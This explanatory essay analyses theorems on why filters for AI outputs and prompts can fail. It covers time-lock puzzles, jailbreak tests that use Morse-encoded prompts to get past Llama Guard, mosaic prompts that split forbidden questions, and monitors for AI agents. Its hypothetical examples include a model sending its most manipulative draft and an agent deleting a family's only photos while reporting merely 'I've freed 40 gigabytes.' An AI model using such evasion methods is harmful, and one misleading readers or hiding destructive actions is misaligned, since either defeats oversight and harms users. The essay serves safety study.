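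The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. In such a puzzle, the sender can hide a message quickly, but anyone else needs a long, fixed amount of computation to recover it. Ball and colleagues use one that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. A computer solves it by repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a second number.

In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by dividing 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2^4, which is 16. A real puzzle replaces 77 with a number far too large to factor. The assumption is that nobody without the factors can finish much faster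 than by doing the squarings in order, even with many computers working in parallel.

Nobody has proved this assumption, though decades of experience in cryptography support it. A quantum computer could break this puzzle. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof method works with those puzzles.

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of a task by a security parameter λ, roughly the length of a secret key. A filter counts as "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, such as λ³. The formal theorem also covers much slower filters, which take up to 2^(ελ) steps for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If λ were 1,000 and ε were 0.1, λ³ would be a billion steps and 2^(ελ) would be about 10^30. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε, so nobody can use it to calculate how large a filter a particular product would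 need.

### The theorem in symbols

Let H(z) be the harm that an answer z does under some standard, with 0 for a harmless answer. For every model M and standard H, there exist a model M′ and a standard H′ such that:

1. H′(z) is high for nearly every answer z that M′ writes.
2. H′(z) = H(z) for nearly every answer z that M writes.
3. For every efficient filter F, the difference |P(F flags an answer from M′) − P(F flags an answer from M)| is negligible, meaning that as λ grows it shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every constant c.

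If M's answers are harmless, the first probability in the third condition is the filter's recall and the second is its false positive rate. The theorem implies that these two rates are practically equal. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of M's answers would catch only about 0.5% of the harmful answers from M′. A filter that catches 95% of those harmful answers would also block about 95% of M's harmless ones.

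"High" in the first condition means that, for each request m in a set of harmful requests, M′ can write answers whose harmfulness under H′ is at least a fixed fraction of the average harmfulness under H of M's own answers to m. If M answered every harmful request safely, this minimum would be zero. The theorem therefore matters only for models that can produce harmful answers, which are also the only models that need a filter.

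The proof also requires M's answers to vary enough. A bank's chatbot that chooses among 50 approved replies has less than six bits of variety in each reply, which is far too little. Limiting the replies is therefore one way for a developer to avoid the theorem, but it makes the assistant much less useful.

### What follows for a real filter

A developer usually starts with a model and a policy, then looks for a filter to suit them. In their theorem, Ball and colleagues instead take M as given, then choose a model M′ and a standard of harm H′ so that filtering fails. This proves that no efficient filter works for every possible model and every possible standard. It doesn't show that such pairs are common, or that any company's model and policy form one.

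The second condition limits the choice of H′ by requiring it to agree with the original standard on nearly everything M writes, so someone who checked H′ against M's answers would find nothing odd. But evaluating H′ can take far more time than any efficient filter has, which is why the filter fails. A rule against telling people to mix bleach with acid is different, because a reader can apply it in seconds.

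Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to construct where it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful, so their result matters only where harm is hard to assess. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. This illustrates the concern, but it isn't an instance of the theorem. Nobody has shown that spotting discrimination in a business plan is as hard as opening a time-lock puzzle, and an experienced employment or consumer lawyer might find it in an afternoon.

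A companion theorem about prompts covers only filters that run much faster than the model. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course, that this theorem doesn't make every deployed model vulnerable, because the harmful model in it is a new one wrapped around the original. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though such a filter might be open to attacks of its own.

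Press coverage was less careful. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that the results should hold for any filter-based system, including future ones. It also reported Gluch's view that the work gives "a resounding no" to whether people can align language models from outside without understanding their internals. That answer is right if "align" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. A developer who wants to know how often a particular filter will fail on a particular model still has to test it.

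*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added tests of 1,097 jailbreak prompts on two small public filters and three models that people had altered to answer harmful questions. Each filter checked the prompt and then the answer. The figures imply that, depending on the model, 20% to 23% of the prompts got past Llama Guard 2 at both stages, and 66% to 71% got past ShieldGemma. These are ordinary misses of the kind that BELLS-O measured. They show that the two filters are weak, but not that a strong filter is impossible.

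In another test, Ball and colleagues put the prompts into simple codes, such as Morse, and asked the model to decode them before answering. The share that got past Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%. They attribute this to the filter having fewer resources than the model. But the text they gave the filter also contained the decoded prompt, so it didn't have to break the code. Its extra mistakes must have another cause, perhaps the long and unusual conversation around the request. They also tried the method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the successes they present is a list of football-betting tips, including advice to set a strict budget, that few people would call dangerous.

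Such attacks hide the question, but the model replies in ordinary language. An output filter can check that reply without decoding anything, so it is better able than a prompt filter to stop them.

### Filters that change the text

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that edit text. Although their study covers filters that modify "prompts or outputs", the theorem covers only a filter that edits the prompt before the model reads it, so it doesn't rule out summarising or rewriting the output. The theorem relies on watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in a text) that survive whatever edits the filter may make. In the formal version, the model and the writer of the prompt also share a secret key.

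The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether summarising can make harmful outputs safe. That probably depends on whether the harm is in the wording or the substance. A new 60-word summary would probably remove harm that depends on exact wording only some readers can decode. No one can currently build a watermark that survives every possible edit, and a summary changes a text far more than light editing does. But an accurate summary would repeat harmful substance, such as the plan to exclude clients.

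### From the preprint to the published paper

The abstract of the 2026 paper puts more weight on prompts than the July 2025 preprint did.

| | Preprint, July 2025 | ICLR paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main results, according to the abstract | Obstacles to filtering both prompts and outputs | Obstacles to filtering harmful prompts when the filter has less computing power than the model |
| What the output filter has to tell apart | Answers from M′ and answers from M | Answers from M′ to harmful prompts and answers from M to any chosen prompt |
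| Standard of harm | An "oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult | A "measure" that they can't consult and that may take much longer to run than either |
| Judgment and intelligence | Title, abstract and main text | Appendix |

The mathematics of the output result hardly changed. It is a second main result in both abstracts, and both versions cover filters that run for up to 2^(ελ) steps. The preprint's proof already allowed the standard of harm to take exponential time to apply, though its main text didn't emphasise this. The prompt theorem was also labelled the main result in the body of the preprint, so the new abstract is partly a change to match the paper.

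Ball and colleagues now state their conclusion more precisely, which makes the condition easier to apply. They write that output filters can't prevent harm if they have less computing power than the "downstream environment", meaning the reader or organisation that uses the answer. The theorem is a worry when getting something harmful out of an answer takes more computation than the filter can do. Bad advice about tablets isn't such a case, because someone can follow it without doing any further work on the answer.

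### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

In the preprint, Ball and colleagues draw a wider conclusion from these results, that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They picture a brain in a vat with a filter on each side, where the brain does the thinking and the filters decide what is safe, and argue that no such arrangement can make the whole system safe. They moved the argument to an appendix in the published paper, but the conference's listing still has the old title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, and the sentence about judgment.

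In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals and could check the outputs of less trustworthy systems. Ball and colleagues reply that even a more powerful checker may miss dangerous outputs. They argue that a checker will fail if it is less capable than the system it oversees, and that if it is equally capable and also trustworthy, a developer could use it for the work instead of the untrusted system. They add that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is.

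A checker needs only the abilities that checking requires, which weakens the dilemma. An accountant auditing a hospital can find fraud without being able to perform surgery, though the hospital still needs surgeons. Likewise, a company may have a trustworthy model that can't write good software but can recognise instructions for a weapon, and may use it to check a less trustworthy model that does write good software.

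The published paper also concludes that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. The theorems don't establish this. The prompt theorem shows that filters much weaker than the model can be defeated, but leaves open how a filter with, say, half the model's computing power would do. The output theorem shows that filters stronger than the model can be defeated, so in the cases it covers, matching resources wouldn't be enough.

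Their practical recommendation is better supported. They want government auditors to have access to a model's internals, such as its weights, because their theorems apply to filters that process only text. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations as the model generates text, so the theorems neither show that the probe will work nor rule it out.

### Does spotting manipulation take as much skill as writing it?

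Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues informally for a more hopeful view of filters that are as capable as the system they check. He suggests that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. A system might write many drafts of a message, predict how each will affect the reader, and send the one most likely to mislead. A filter that was equally good at predicting effects would foresee the same effect from that draft, and could block it or warn the reader.

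The filter sees only the chosen draft, so a very persuasive message might be the best of ten drafts or the only one an honest person wrote. Suppose 1% of senders are manipulators who send the most persuasive of ten drafts, and everyone else sends the first thing they write. An honest sender sends a message in the top tenth for persuasiveness 10% of the time, and a manipulator does so 65% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such message raises the probability that the sender is a manipulator from 1% to about 6%. Three in a row from the same sender raise it to about 74%.

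This calculation treats persuasiveness as suspicious, but a doctor with strong evidence for a treatment may also send three very persuasive messages. To distinguish the doctor from a manipulator, the filter has to assess whether the claims are true and the reasoning is sound. In ethical or political disputes, there may be no agreed way to do this, even if the filter accurately predicts what readers will believe afterwards.

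Even a filter as skilled as the writer of a message may lack information the writer has. A con artist can write "I sold the car in March" in seconds, while an investigator might need a week to disprove it. Time-lock puzzles use the same kind of gap, because the person who chose the two factors can create a puzzle in a few steps, while others need a very long computation to solve it.

On many other tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a few minutes, while solving a hard one takes much longer. A small program can verify a long mathematical proof if every step is written out in a formal language. Some harms are also easy to check for. A filter can detect that an answer lists the ingredients and steps for a poison without expertise in chemistry, and some of the best filters in BELLS-O were small models. Christiano's estimate understates how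 well weak filters can catch such harms, and it overstates how well strong filters can catch false statements about private events.

A developer should therefore choose a filter's size by comparing the work needed to recognise a particular harm with the time, information and computing power the filter has for it, because no general rule determines how large a filter should be relative to the model.

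### Harm spread over several answers

Some harm escapes an output filter however much computing power it has, because a user can combine harmless answers for a harmful purpose. Suppose a man has seen a photo of a woman in an orange running shirt and wants to find her alone. He asks a chatbot which local club wears orange, where it meets on Tuesdays, and which paths nearby have no street lights. Each answer is accurate and would help a new member of the club, but together they help him stalk her.

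Even a perfect classifier of single answers would pass all three, because no single answer is harmful.

People can use this weakness on purpose. Ball and colleagues describe a method called "mosaic prompts", which Glukhov and colleagues proposed in 2024. The user breaks a forbidden question into smaller ones that each look harmless, then combines the answers. This requires enough knowledge to divide the question and fit the answers together, so experts can use the method but some other people cannot.

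A filter that reads the whole conversation can catch the stalker if he asks all three questions in one sitting. If he spreads them over a month, the service has to link his conversations, as Anthropic's monitoring of computer use did. Linking can make a signal much stronger. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1% of them ask each of the three questions for unrelated reasons, and five stalkers ask all three. Flagging everyone who asks about unlit paths would pick out about 100,000 people, while flagging only those who ask all three questions would pick out about 15, including the five stalkers.

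In reality, interests overlap, so many more innocent runners would ask all three questions. Linking conversations also means keeping records of what people ask, with the privacy risks that AI Dungeon's players discovered. The stalker can still open three accounts, or put each question to a different company's chatbot so that no single company's filter receives all three.

### Actions that come before the answer

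An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, send emails or buy goods, for example. The model writes a command, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. It repeats this loop and writes an answer for the user only at the end.

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. The agent deletes a folder that holds the only copy of the family's photos, then reports, "I've freed 40 gigabytes." The report is true, polite and harmless, so a filter will pass it. Blocking it would only keep the user from learning what had happened, because the photos are already gone.

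A check can prevent the damage only if it comes between the command and the software that carries it out. The monitor that OpenAI added for Astra in 2026 can likewise stop a task before there is an answer to filter.

A command is often harder to judge than an answer, because its effect depends on things outside the text. Deleting a folder is harmless if a backup exists, but the command looks the same whether or not one does. A monitor would have to look for the backup or ask the user.

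False alarms add up over an agent's many steps, as they do when a filter checks an answer sentence by sentence. If a task has 100 steps and each check has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping the task, about 39% of harmless tasks will stop at least once. A developer could check only the steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting files, sending messages and making payments. If a task has four of those, the figure falls to about 2%.

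Checking only some steps saves work, but the developer has to know in advance which steps matter. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and later posts a summary of "today's work" on a public website. Both steps are ordinary, and a check on the second alone could miss the leak because the summary may not reveal that its contents were confidential. The check would also need a record of what the agent had read.
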